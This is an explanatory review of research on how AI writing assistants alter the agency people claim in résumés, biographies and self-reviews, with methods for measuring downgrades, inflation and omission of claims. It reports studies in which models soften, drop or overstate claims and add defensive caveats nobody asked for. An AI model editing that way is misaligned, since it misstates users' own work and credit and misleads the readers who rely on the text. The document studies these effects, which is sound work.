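# How AI writing assistants change the agency people claim in their own self-descriptions

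## What an agency claim is and how an edit can weaken it

AI writing assistants use large language models to draft and revise text on request. Many people use them to revise descriptions of their own work, such as cover letters, résumés, short professional biographies and annual self-reviews. They usually ask for something modest, such as "make this clearer", but the model can also change how much the writer claims to have done. For example, it may change "I led the project" to "I helped with the project" while making the prose smoother and adding nothing false.

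An agency claim is a statement in which the writer appears as the one who decided, started, led or achieved something. As of late 2026, no published study appears to count how often AI edits weaken such claims in people's self-descriptions. The evidence comes from related research, such as studies of how models describe other people and of how people rate themselves.

### Agency and communion

The word "agency" comes from social psychology, where it is paired with "communion". Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, trace the pair to the psychologist David Bakan. Agency covers the qualities people need to reach their goals, such as ambition and capability, while communion covers those that start and sustain relationships, such as friendliness and fairness. A common shorthand for the two is "getting ahead" and "getting along".

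Using questionnaires from 1,808 people in six countries, Abele and colleagues found that agency splits into competence (ability) and assertiveness (drive and self-confidence), while communion splits into warmth and morality. An edit can therefore keep the competence in a self-description and drop the assertiveness. For example, "I made the pricing decision" might become "I brought strong analytical skills to the pricing decision", which is complimentary but no longer identifies who made the decision. Abele and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's judgments of status depended more on assertiveness than on competence, so such an edit may make the writer seem somewhat less senior.

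Researchers who study language models apply the same distinction between agency and communion to wording. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) defines agentic language as showing someone speaking assertively, influencing others or initiating tasks, and communal language as showing someone caring for others, giving assistance or sustaining relationships. A text can contain plenty of both. In "I led the team and looked after its two newest members", the second half doesn't reduce the agency expressed in the first. An edit reduces agency when it replaces agentic wording with communal wording.

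### What an edit can do to a claim

A downgrade is an edit that reduces the responsibility, initiative or credit the writer claims, and an inflation is an edit that increases it. Both terms compare the edited text with the draft, regardless of what really happened. An edit that removes a boast is therefore still a downgrade, even if it improves the text.

In the table below, an edit is a downgrade if it replaces the wording in the middle column with the wording in the right column, and an inflation if it does the reverse.

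| What changes | The writer claims more | The writer claims less |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | I led the hiring round. | I helped with the hiring round. |
| Subject | I built the booking system. | The booking system was built. |
| Pronoun | I wrote the safety plan. | We wrote the safety plan. |
| Hedge | My changes cut delivery times. | My changes may have cut delivery times. |
| Scope | I set the budget for the festival. | I set budgets for parts of the festival. |
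| Place | "I founded the clinic" opens the biography. | The same sentence closes the fourth paragraph. |
| Omission | I proposed the merger of the two teams and carried it out. | I carried out the merger of the two teams. |

Verbs convey agency even apart from their meaning. *The verb–self link* describes experiments in which people rated invented words that shared a stem and differed only in their endings. They judged the verb "to frosh" more agentic than the adjective "froshive" or the noun "froshness", but did not judge the verbs more pleasant or more communal. If real words behave the same way, changing "I managed the budget" to "responsible for budget management" makes the writer seem less agentic, even though it sounds more professional. Rating nonsense words is very different from reading a résumé, however, so the effect may not carry over.

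A self-description loses the writer as its subject mostly through the passive voice. In a passive sentence, the thing acted upon becomes the subject, and the doer moves to an optional phrase with "by" or disappears (*Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, 2026). About 70% of passives name no doer, according to estimates cited in *A computational text analysis investigation of the relation between personal and linguistic agency* (Simchon, Hadar and Gilead, 2023). Most readers of a résumé will guess that the writer built the booking system, but a colleague who only watched could truthfully write "the booking system was built" too.

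Such wording can change how readers assign responsibility. Simchon and colleagues report earlier experiments in which observers blamed people more, and punished them more harshly, when the account of an incident named them as the doer. Credit may well follow the same pattern, but that is an extrapolation from experiments on blame.

However, grammar alone does not settle whether a claim is weak. "I was chosen as most likely to succeed", an example from the same paper, is passive but still flatters the speaker. The pronoun "I" is also an unreliable sign of agency. It appears in both "I call the shots" and "I was told to wait", and people use it more during episodes of depression, when their sense of control tends to be low. Changing "I" to "we" can make a sentence about the safety plan more accurate if three people wrote it, but it wrongly shares the credit if only one did.

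Hedges and changes of scope still present the writer as the doer, but a hedge casts doubt on the achievement and a narrower scope makes it smaller. Moving or omitting a claim is harder to spot, because every remaining sentence may be the writer's own, word for word. For example, a reader who stops after the first paragraph of the biography never learns that its subject founded a clinic.

### One résumé bullet, edited faithfully and unfaithfully

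Suppose that a clinic administrator drafts this line:

> I had the idea of changing how the clinic checks patients in, and I led the five people who did it, which got the average wait down from 40 minutes to 25.

It is too long for a résumé and reads like speech. A faithful edit repairs both faults:

> Proposed a new patient check-in process and led the five-person team that introduced it, cutting the average wait from 40 minutes to 25.

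Hardly a phrase survives intact, yet the administrator still had the idea, still led the team and still takes credit for the result. Now a downgrade:

> Helped a five-person team introduce a new patient check-in process, contributing to a drop in the average wait from 40 minutes to 25.

And an inflation:

> Conceived and directed a transformation of patient care across the clinic, cutting the average wait from 40 minutes to 25.

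Every statement in the downgraded line is true. There was a team of five, it introduced a new process, the waiting times are right, and the administrator helped. Anyone who leads a team also helps it, so "led" implies "helped", but not the reverse. A fact-checker who checks whether the draft supports each statement in the edited line will therefore approve them all. With the same method, the fact-checker would catch the inflation, because the draft mentions check-in but not patient care in general.

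To catch the downgrade, the checker has to start from the draft and look for each of its claims in the edit. The edit omits the writer's idea and leadership, and it reduces sole credit for the shorter wait to shared credit. Framing fidelity is the degree to which a rewrite keeps the strength and ownership of each claim as well as its facts. The downgraded bullet is factually accurate but has low framing fidelity.

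Readers infer more than a sentence strictly implies. They expect applicants to make the strongest claim they can defend, so a hiring manager who sees "helped" will conclude that somebody else led. Linguists call this kind of inference a scalar implicature. Similarly, "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed. The administrator's line is true, but it gives the hiring manager a false belief about who ran the project.

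### Tone, confidence and voice

People who dislike an AI edit often complain that it sounds flat, timid or unlike them. These qualities are different from a downgrade, though they can occur together.

Tone is how positive or negative a text sounds. "I was thrilled to support such a wonderful team" sounds positive but claims almost no agency, while "I shut the programme down" sounds negative and claims a great deal. Software that scores tone cannot tell agentic language from communal language. When Wan and Chang used a sentiment classifier to sort sentences into the two groups, it was right 52.28% of the time, little better than chance, so they had to train a separate classifier for agency. An edit that makes a self-review more upbeat could therefore raise its sentiment score while weakening every claim of agency in it.

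*The Effects of AI Assistance on Self-Promotion* (Koch, Kragl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which is a belief the writer holds, from self-promotion, which is how people present their abilities to others. The researchers asked 600 participants in China to write about how well they would do on an upcoming test of mathematics and logic, and then to revise the text. Half received a link to a chatbot for the revision. The chatbot group's texts became more positive and gained more first-person assertions of ability. Yet these writers were slightly less confident than the control group, predicting scores about a quarter of a question lower on the ten-question test.

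Asserting an ability is different from claiming agency. "I am a strong leader" is confident but names no act. Someone who writes "I closed the plant, and I am still not sure that it was right" takes complete responsibility for an act while doubting whether it was right.

Voice is the set of habits that makes a text sound like one particular person. The faithful edit of the administrator's bullet removes nearly all of it by changing "I had the idea" to "proposed" and dropping the chatty rhythm. Some writers would mind that, but losing voice is different from losing the agency claim. An edit can just as easily keep the chatty rhythm and shrink the speaker's role ("I pitched in when the clinic changed how it checks patients in").

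### Why the wording matters

Many people start from a self-description that undersells them. The best-controlled evidence comes from *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* (Exley and Kessler, 2022), which recruited 3,892 people online. In the main version of the experiment, participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions on mathematics and science and then rated their own performance. They knew that an "employer", another participant, might see one of those ratings and nothing else before deciding whether to hire them and at what wage. When asked to rate their agreement with "I performed well on the test" from 0 to 100, women gave answers 12.68 points lower than men with the same score, a gap equal to 24% of the average answer of 53.

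Part of the gap came from mistaken beliefs about their scores. Across the experiments that used this test, women answered slightly more questions correctly than men (9.94 against 9.34) but guessed that they had answered fewer (8.77 against 11.05). When Exley and Kessler told participants their exact score and how it compared with the scores of 100 other people, the gap shrank to about 7 points. A gap of the same size appeared when no employer would see the answers, so it was not caused by men boasting for money. In a further study of 10,637 school pupils, the gap was already present in the sixth grade.

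The gender gap in self-ratings had limits. Women and men rated their own performance on a verbal skills test similarly, and they differed little or not at all when they rated someone else's performance in mathematics and science. In their Chinese sample, Koch and colleagues found a gap of about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The employers took the ratings at face value. Each extra point on the 100-point scale raised the chance of being hired by about one percentage point, which left women 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to be hired than men who had done equally well. Exley and Kessler also showed other participants the average self-ratings of men and women and paid them for accurate guesses about the real scores. These participants did not correct for the gap and guessed that the men had done better.

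All of these results are based on numerical scales. Participants also described their performance in their own words, but Exley and Kessler left those answers out of the main analysis because free text is hard to score. The closest measure to wording was a question with six labels from "terrible" to "exceptional", on which women placed themselves about 0.6 of a step lower than men. In *How Did You Do?*, Kessler describes women calling a performance "good" when an equally successful man would call it "very good" or "exceptional". An edit from "led" to "helped" is a similar step down, but the assistant makes it instead of the writer.

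*The Gender Gap in Performance Reviews* (Abraham, 2023) found a similar pattern in more than 100,000 workplace reviews from 170 companies in 12 industries. Women rated their own performance lower than men did, and the difference remained after Abraham accounted for how managers and colleagues had rated the same workers. These are also ratings, so they cannot show whether the women wrote about their work in weaker terms.

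A low self-rating can also lower the manager's rating. In Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), the economist Iris Bohnet describes a multinational financial company where managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own, and the two were closely correlated. One year a technical fault hid the new self-ratings from managers. The correlation weakened, though managers seem to have relied on the previous year's self-ratings instead. New hires had no previous self-ratings. Women of color gave themselves the lowest ratings in the company and normally received the lowest ratings from managers too, but among that year's new hires, managers rated them level with white women and men.

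## How framing fidelity is measured

Researchers can measure how an edit changes a self-description in two ways. They can score the draft and the rewrite separately and subtract one score from the other, or compare the two side by side and judge in which version the writer claims more agency. Researchers built most of the available tools for other material, such as film scripts, Wikipedia biographies and scientific findings.

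### Scoring a single text

The simplest method is to count words. A researcher lists agentic words, such as "led" and "achieved", and communal words, such as "supported" and "helped", and a program counts how often each kind appears. The same method works for hedges. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of how wording affects AI reviewers of scientific papers, measures expressed confidence by counting hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly") per 1,000 words. Counting takes little effort and anyone can check the results, but no list covers all the ways people describe their work. For example, "The clinic exists because of me" is a strong agency claim but contains no agentic verb.

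A connotation frame records what a verb implies about its subject and its object. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) collected such frames for agency and power. A verb conveys high agency if its subject seems powerful, decisive and able to push their own story forward. Someone who "assesses" things sounds more like a decision-maker than someone who "accepts" them. Power compares the subject with the object. "He implored the tribunal" places the tribunal above him, while "he demanded" places him above the tribunal. Three crowdworkers rated each verb in a sentence with placeholders, such as "X rescued Y", so that no name or pronoun could sway them. They rated 2,000 verbs for agency and 1,700 for power. To score a new text, a program finds the subject of each verb and looks the verb up.

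The method is still in use. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies it to Wikipedia's accounts of wars. It has some drawbacks for self-descriptions. The raters' agreement on agency was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and two raters chose the same label about half the time. They rarely gave opposite labels, so most of the disagreement was over whether a verb was moderate. They also rated 78.1% of the verbs as high in agency. Résumé verbs are probably even more concentrated at the high end, which would make it hard to distinguish "directed" from "coordinated".

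A program can also attribute agency to the wrong party. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) describes a sentence in which the subject of "violate" was "homosexual relationships". The method attributed high agency to homosexual people, although the sentence did not describe them as doing anything. A similar error could occur in first-person text. A program that searches the subject for first-person words would find "my" in "My manager led the project" and attribute the agency to the writer. Résumé bullets such as "Led a team of five" pose a different problem because they have no written subject.

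A researcher can also train a classifier on labeled examples instead of looking words up. Wan and Chang built the Language Agency Classification dataset for this, with 3,724 sentences. They split Wikipedia biographies into sentences and dropped each one's first two and last sentences, which mostly give birth dates and current status. They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase every remaining sentence twice, once to stress achievement and once to stress social ties or service. Two native English speakers labeled each paraphrase as agentic, communal or neutral. Their labels and the style requested in the prompt each counted as one vote, and the majority decided the final label. If all three differed, another annotator decided. Annotators could choose "neutral", but the finished dataset has only agentic and communal labels.

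A small language model trained on these sentences labeled 91.69% of 373 test sentences correctly, against 46.65% for word matching. A program that called every sentence communal would also score 46.65%, because 174 of the 373 are communal. The word lists apparently matched so little of the text that every sentence got a default label. The low score shows that the lists covered these sentences poorly, but it doesn't show that the listed words are misleading when they appear.

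The classifier's score may also be inflated, because the training and test sentences came from the same model following the same prompt. The classifier may partly have learned how GPT-3.5 writes when prompted for a communal style. Its accuracy on sentences that people wrote about themselves is unknown.

Wan and Chang turn the sentence labels into a score for a whole text, the agentic-communal ratio gap. For a text with $A$ agentic and $C$ communal sentences,

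$$\text{ratio gap} = 100 \times \frac{A - C}{A + C}$$

The gap runs from −100, when every sentence is communal, to +100, when every sentence is agentic. A biography with seven agentic sentences and three communal ones has a gap of 40. If an edit makes one of the agentic sentences communal, the gap falls to 20. Wan and Chang average the gap over many texts about each demographic group and compare the averages.

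That is a reasonable way to compare large sets of texts about other people, but a two-way label misses a good deal in first-person text:

- **Neutral sentences.** "I joined the firm in 2015" is neither agentic nor communal, but the classifier must choose one.
- **Degree.** "I led the merger" and "I co-led the merger" would probably both count as agentic, although the second claims less.
- **Ownership.** "Our director rebuilt the department while I took notes" is an agentic sentence, but the agency belongs to the director.
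- **Omission.** If all ten sentences of a biography are agentic, it scores 100. After an edit deletes the sentence about founding a clinic, it still scores 100.

A graded score would help measure differences of degree. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes BERTAgent, a language model trained to estimate how much agency a text expresses. Its score could in principle change when "led" becomes "co-led", but a single score for the whole text doesn't show whose agency is being expressed or which claim was lost.

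### Comparing a draft with its rewrite

Similarity scores are a common way to check whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of its source. They convert both texts into lists of numbers and measure how close they are, but they barely reflect changes in agency. *POWERTRANSFORMER* (2020) presents a model built to raise or lower the agency of a character in a sentence, for instance by changing "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" to "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". On test sentences, the model reached the intended level of agency 86% of the time, as measured with connotation frames, while the similarity between input and output stayed at 0.96. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewrites of personal stories can likewise shift the narrator's stance.

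*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses "fidelity" to mean how readily writers accept suggestions and how much effort they spend repairing them. Acceptance is no substitute for measuring framing fidelity either, because a writer can accept an edit without noticing that it downgrades the agency they claimed.

The most thorough work on comparing drafts with rewrites concerns certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether language models preserve the confidence of a claim when they rephrase it. Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$, the change in certainty is

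$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which $\delta$ is not zero. It is the sum of the upward shifts, where $\delta > 0$, and the downward shifts, where $\delta < 0$:

$$\text{CD} = \text{CD}_{\uparrow} + \text{CD}_{\downarrow}$$

Measuring strengthened and weakened claims separately matters because opposite errors cancel out in an average. A model that strengthens 20% of claims and weakens another 20% by the same amount has an average change of zero, even though it distorted 40% of the claims.

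Nobody can observe $c(x)$ directly. Belem and colleagues first tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but the scores bunched near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore estimated the difference with a model judge, a language model that compares or scores texts in place of human raters. Their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which was the original. It had to reason about the sources of certainty in each and then choose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B".

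A text's position tends to bias model judges, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the same text won both times but by different amounts, the researchers kept the weaker verdict. If a different text won each time, they counted the pair as a tie.

To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs in the same way. They agreed with one another only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts still correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, while a typical person's verdicts correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one rater, though a single rater isn't very reliable on this question.

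Belem and colleagues then had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user would write. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty differed from the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
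| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

These are small or older models, but larger ones had the same problem. On the news task, the rate was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version.

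These rates count even very slight differences as distortion. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" verdicts, distortion on the news task dropped to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Some of the slight differences may be the judge's errors. In an early trial, the researchers gave it 100 pairs written to express equal certainty, and its verdicts showed a consistent difference in 13. Human annotators also found such pairs hard, so a few of the 13 may have been real differences. Still, the lowest rate in the table is no higher than 13%.

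Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often on the radiology sentences. The direction also depended on how confident the original sentence was. Four of the five models strengthened 50–75% of the most tentative scientific sentences. Models weakened 20–50% of the most confident scientific sentences, but fewer than 16% of the confident radiology sentences. The results for confident sentences are more relevant to self-descriptions, because people usually state what they did at work without a hedge.

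Repeated rewriting can make the drift worse. When each model paraphrased its own output five times, the scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round and then settled, but the radiology sentences kept gaining certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share it weakened stayed about the same. In one chain, the wording about effusions went from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present". People often edit a cover letter several times, so a measure has to compare each version with the original draft, because comparing only neighboring versions could miss most of the change.

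Belem and colleagues also tested instructions on the scientific sentences. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to invent anything, and finally one to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tilt toward stronger claims. About two rewrites in five still differed from their source, but the errors were now roughly balanced between stronger and weaker claims, so the average change alone would not reveal them.

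Certainty is related to agency but distinct from it. "I may have led the project" is less certain than "I led the project" but describes the same role, while "I definitely helped with the project" is more certain but describes a smaller one. A judge that compares only confidence might find no difference between "I led the project" and "I helped with the project", since neither contains a hedge. Belem and colleagues give a switch between active and passive voice as an example of a negligible difference. This switch usually doesn't affect certainty, but changing "I built the booking system" to "the booking system was built" removes the builder. Their finding that models tend to inflate certainty is therefore not evidence that models inflate agency. Their method can still be applied to agency, with a blind comparison in both orders, a check against human raters, and separate reporting of upward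 and downward shifts.

### A measure that follows each claim

A cover letter may contain a dozen agency claims, and an edit can strengthen two of them and drop another, so one verdict for the whole text is too coarse. Belem and colleagues met this problem when they moved from sentences to 500 whole abstracts. They added an alignment step in which the judge found each claim's counterpart in the rewrite before comparing the two. They have not yet validated this version against human raters.

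*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models revise paragraphs of computer science papers, has the closest published measure to what agency requires. A model lists the claims in the original paragraph and marks each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested settings), retracted or dropped in the rewrite. The softening rate, which is the share of claims weakened or scoped, was 3–11% when the prompt asked only for polishing and 14–33% under most prompts that mentioned peer review. When the researchers repeated the tracking with two other models, those models agreed on which writing model retracted the most claims but agreed less on which claims it had retracted, so overall rates may be more trustworthy than verdicts on single claims.

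Liao and colleagues track how strongly a paper asserts its conclusions, not who gets credit for the work. A measure of agency can use the same structure but replace their categories with grades of responsibility. The version below combines these published parts, but no study has yet used or validated it.

1. **List the claims.** From the draft alone, list every statement in which the writer decided, started, led or achieved something.
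2. **Align them.** For each claim, find the passage in the rewrite that describes the same act, if there is one.
3. **Grade both versions.** Give 3 if the writer appears as the sole lead or author of the act, 2 if the writer shares that role, 1 if the writer only helped or took part, and 0 if the claim is absent.
4. **Compare the grades.**

Let $g_i$ be the grade of claim $i$ in the draft and $h_i$ its grade in the rewrite. With $N$ claims in the draft, the three rates are

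$$\text{downgrade rate} = \frac{\#\{i : h_i < g_i\}}{N}$$

$$\text{inflation rate} = \frac{\#\{i : h_i > g_i\}}{N}$$

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{\#\{i : h_i = 0\}}{N}$$

where # means "the number of". Every omission is also a downgrade, so the omission rate is the part of the downgrade rate that comes from claims disappearing altogether. Claims that appear only in the rewrite have no draft grade and need a separate count.

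The clinic administrator's résumé bullet, which made three claims, shows how the grading works.

| Claim | Draft | Faithful edit | Downgraded edit | Inflated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the idea | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Led the team | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cut the wait | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The measure separates the faithful edit from the downgraded one, which has a downgrade rate of 100% and an omission rate of 33%. But it detects no problem in the inflated edit, which turned a check-in process into "a transformation of patient care across the clinic". That edit enlarges the scope of the work without changing the administrator's role. The grades measure only ownership, so scope and certainty need separate comparisons. A claim that starts at 3 also cannot be graded higher, so it helps to report the rates separately for claims that start at 1, 2 and 3, as Belem and colleagues did for low and high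 certainty.

Model judges can grade at scale, but they may miss a change in meaning more often when the text around it has been reworded. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted a single change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four model judges whether the result still meant the same as the source. The judges then assessed a version in which another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. They wrongly approved the reworded version more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points depending on the judge. One judge noted a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. Giving the judges a short checklist of features to compare, including qualifications, frequency and scope, cut false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

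The comparison is imperfect because the rewording sometimes changed other claims too. It still suggests that a judge should grade one aligned claim at a time, with the four grades defined, which is closer to the checklist condition than asking whether two whole cover letters mean the same thing. The judge should also not see the writer's name, because a judge that grades men's and women's claims differently could create the gap the study is looking for.

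### Noise, and gaps between groups

Language models usually give a different answer each time, so two rewrites of the same draft will differ even when the request is the same. The size of that difference is the noise floor. A researcher can estimate it by having the model edit each draft twice under identical conditions and counting the claims that receive different grades. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, a "null test" on two samples from the same model, where any effect detected is due to a fault in the measure.

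The noise floor matters most when a study compares groups, for example drafts with women's names and drafts with men's names. The gap between groups is one downgrade rate minus the other. Suppose that a study grades 200 claims in each group and finds downgrades in 30 claims (15%) in group A and 18 claims (9%) in group B. The numbers are invented, but they are of the same order as the softening rates that Liao and colleagues report. The gap is 6 percentage points. If all the claims are independent, its standard error is

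$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.3 points, on either side of the estimate, from −0.3 to 12.3 points. Because the interval includes zero, the difference could be due to chance, even though group A's claims were downgraded two-thirds more often than group B's.

More claims would help. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the true rates really are 15% and 9%, four out of five such studies will detect the gap. The number of claims needed in each group is roughly

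$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.09 \times 0.91)}{0.06^2} \approx 460$$

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. A smaller gap is much harder to detect, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of claims required.

Even 460 is optimistic, because claims from one draft are not independent. They share a writer, a style and a single run of the model. If the model adopts a modest tone for a cover letter, it may soften four claims at once, and those four downgrades are closer to one observation than to four. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes out the correction, which adds a term for each pair of results from the same cluster. In this case a cluster is a draft:

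$$\text{clustered SE} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{drafts } c}\ \sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\, d_{cj}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, and $d_{ci}$ is the result for claim $i$ of draft $c$ (1 if the rewrite downgraded it, 0 if not) minus the overall downgrade rate. When claims in the same draft tend to have the same result, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

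If every draft has $m$ claims and the correlation between claims in a draft is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five claims per draft and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The interval in the example widens from 6.3 to about 8.5 points each way, and the study needs about 830 claims per group, from about 165 drafts. The researcher can also estimate the interval by drawing drafts at random with replacement, keeping each draft's claims together, recalculating the gap, and repeating this many times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters, and Liao and colleagues resampled whole papers for the same reason.

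Pairing can recover much of the lost precision. The researcher turns each draft into a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for one demographic cue, such as the name at the top. Some claims are easy to downgrade whoever makes them, perhaps because the draft words them clumsily. Because both groups get the same drafts, neither ends up with more of these claims by chance, as can happen in an unpaired study. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models on one set of questions.

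Suppose that the example came from such a design, with the same 200 claims under name A and name B:

| | Downgraded under B | Not downgraded under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Downgraded under A** | 14 | 16 |
| **Not downgraded under A** | 4 | 166 |

The rates are still 15% and 9%, but the 14 claims that lost strength under both names and the 166 that lost it under neither provide no evidence about the effect of the name. The other 20 lost strength under only one name, and they split 16 to 4. If the name made no difference, each of these claims would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Kaliutau used to compare the judges' verdicts with and without the rewording. For the judge with the smallest effect, 17 passages switched from rejected to approved and none switched back, which would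 happen by chance about once in 65,000 times if both directions were equally likely.

In the paired example, the interval for the gap shrinks to about 4.3 points each way, from 1.7 to 10.3, and no longer includes zero. It shrinks because mostly the same claims were downgraded under both names. If only three claims had been downgraded under both, the interval would be almost as wide as in the unpaired study. Pairing doesn't make the claims within a draft independent, so the resampling still has to draw whole drafts, keeping both versions of each together.

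The noise floor also helps in reading the table. Suppose two rewrites under the same name also disagree about 20 of the 200 claims. Then changing the name causes no more disagreement than rerunning the model, and a study that reported only "the edits differed on 10% of claims" would have measured noise. But noise does not explain why the disagreements between the two names split 16 to 4, since disagreements between two runs under the same name should split about evenly.

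The judge's errors tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. If a judge catches 80% of real downgrades and wrongly flags 5% of intact claims, true downgrade rates of 15% and 9% would appear as about 16.3% and 11.8%. The measured gap would be 4.5 points instead of 6, and an unpaired study would need about 930 independent claims per group instead of 460. To estimate the judge's error rates, human raters would have to grade a sample of the same claims without knowing which text was the draft or whose name was on it.

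## What ordinary editing does to first-person claims

No published study appears to have counted how many agency claims an AI edit weakens in a cover letter, biography or self-review. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines the launch of an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, a large online labor platform. Of the workers who had access, 64.6% used it at least once, and 16.8% of all cover letters involved it. Access improved the match between letters and job postings by 0.16 standard deviations and may have helped workers hear back from employers. These results don't show whether applicants claimed more or less credit than they would have without the tool.

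*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) includes a prompt for rewriting résumé summaries that tells models not to "exaggerate or downplay seniority, scope, or impact". The instruction implies that both are real risks, but it is not evidence of how often either happens.

The available figures come from research papers, business reports, personal stories, student essays and short texts about an upcoming test. In most of the rewriting studies, models removed some of the writer's presence, but in the one experiment on self-promotion, AI help added claims.

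### Counts of weakened claims

The closest figure to a downgrade rate is the softening rate that Liao and colleagues measured in research papers. When the prompt was only "Please polish it", the share of claims softened ranged from 3% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 11% for GPT-4o, and no model retracted more than 0.2% of claims. Polishing the same paragraph again changed little. Between the first and third rounds, the share of claims softened rose from 10% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 6% to 7% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 5.5. None of these three models had dropped more than 2% of claims.

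Even a low rate of softening per claim could affect many cover letters. If these rates applied to a letter with ten claims, and the model treated each claim independently, the chance of at least one softened claim would be 26% at the lower rate and 69% at the higher one.

However, there are good reasons not to rely on those numbers. The softening rate doesn't measure who gets credit for the work, so an edit that changed "we built a faster parser" to "a faster parser was built" would probably count as keeping the claim. Some of the softening may also be measurement error. When Liao and colleagues ran their claim tracker twice on a sample of rewrites, 87% of the claims got the same label both times.

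Applicants also tend to want more than polish. When asked to maximize a paper's chances of acceptance, models softened 11–20% of claims. That request resembles "help me get this job", but nobody has tested whether models edit for a hiring manager the way they edit for a peer reviewer.

In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short drafts about business projects into reports of about 500 words for a supervisor. The reports were more than twice as long as the drafts, but a second model that compared them found that the reports kept 409 of the 509 original claims and added 59 defensive statements. For example, one draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five, and the report added that delivering the technology "alone would not demonstrate that the project's objectives have been achieved".

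A fifth of the claims were lost, a worse result than in the polished research papers. But expanding a draft gives a model much more freedom than editing one, and no human checked the counts. The total of 100 missing claims also doesn't distinguish claims the model weakened from claims it left out. Most importantly, the claims described projects, while an agency claim describes what the writer did in them.

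### Personal stories lose some of their narrator

For *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person stories. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking about their lives. Each model rewrote each story three times, once per prompt, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, one asked only for a rewrite, and one asked for an improvement that preserved "the author's voice and emotional tone".

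Under the plain improvement prompt, first-person pronouns became 8.6% less frequent. A story with 12 per 100 words would end up with about 11. The effect size was −0.57, conventionally a medium effect, so the average change was a little over half the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, about seven in ten rewrites used first-person pronouns less often than the original.

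Pronouns are a rough guide to agency. Van Nuenen counted "we" and "our" along with "I" and "my", so an edit from "I wrote the safety plan" to "we wrote the safety plan" would not change the total. Other edits remove a pronoun without changing who acts. One narrator began a sentence with "While I was scrolling through the server", and Claude shortened the opening to "While scrolling through the server one evening".

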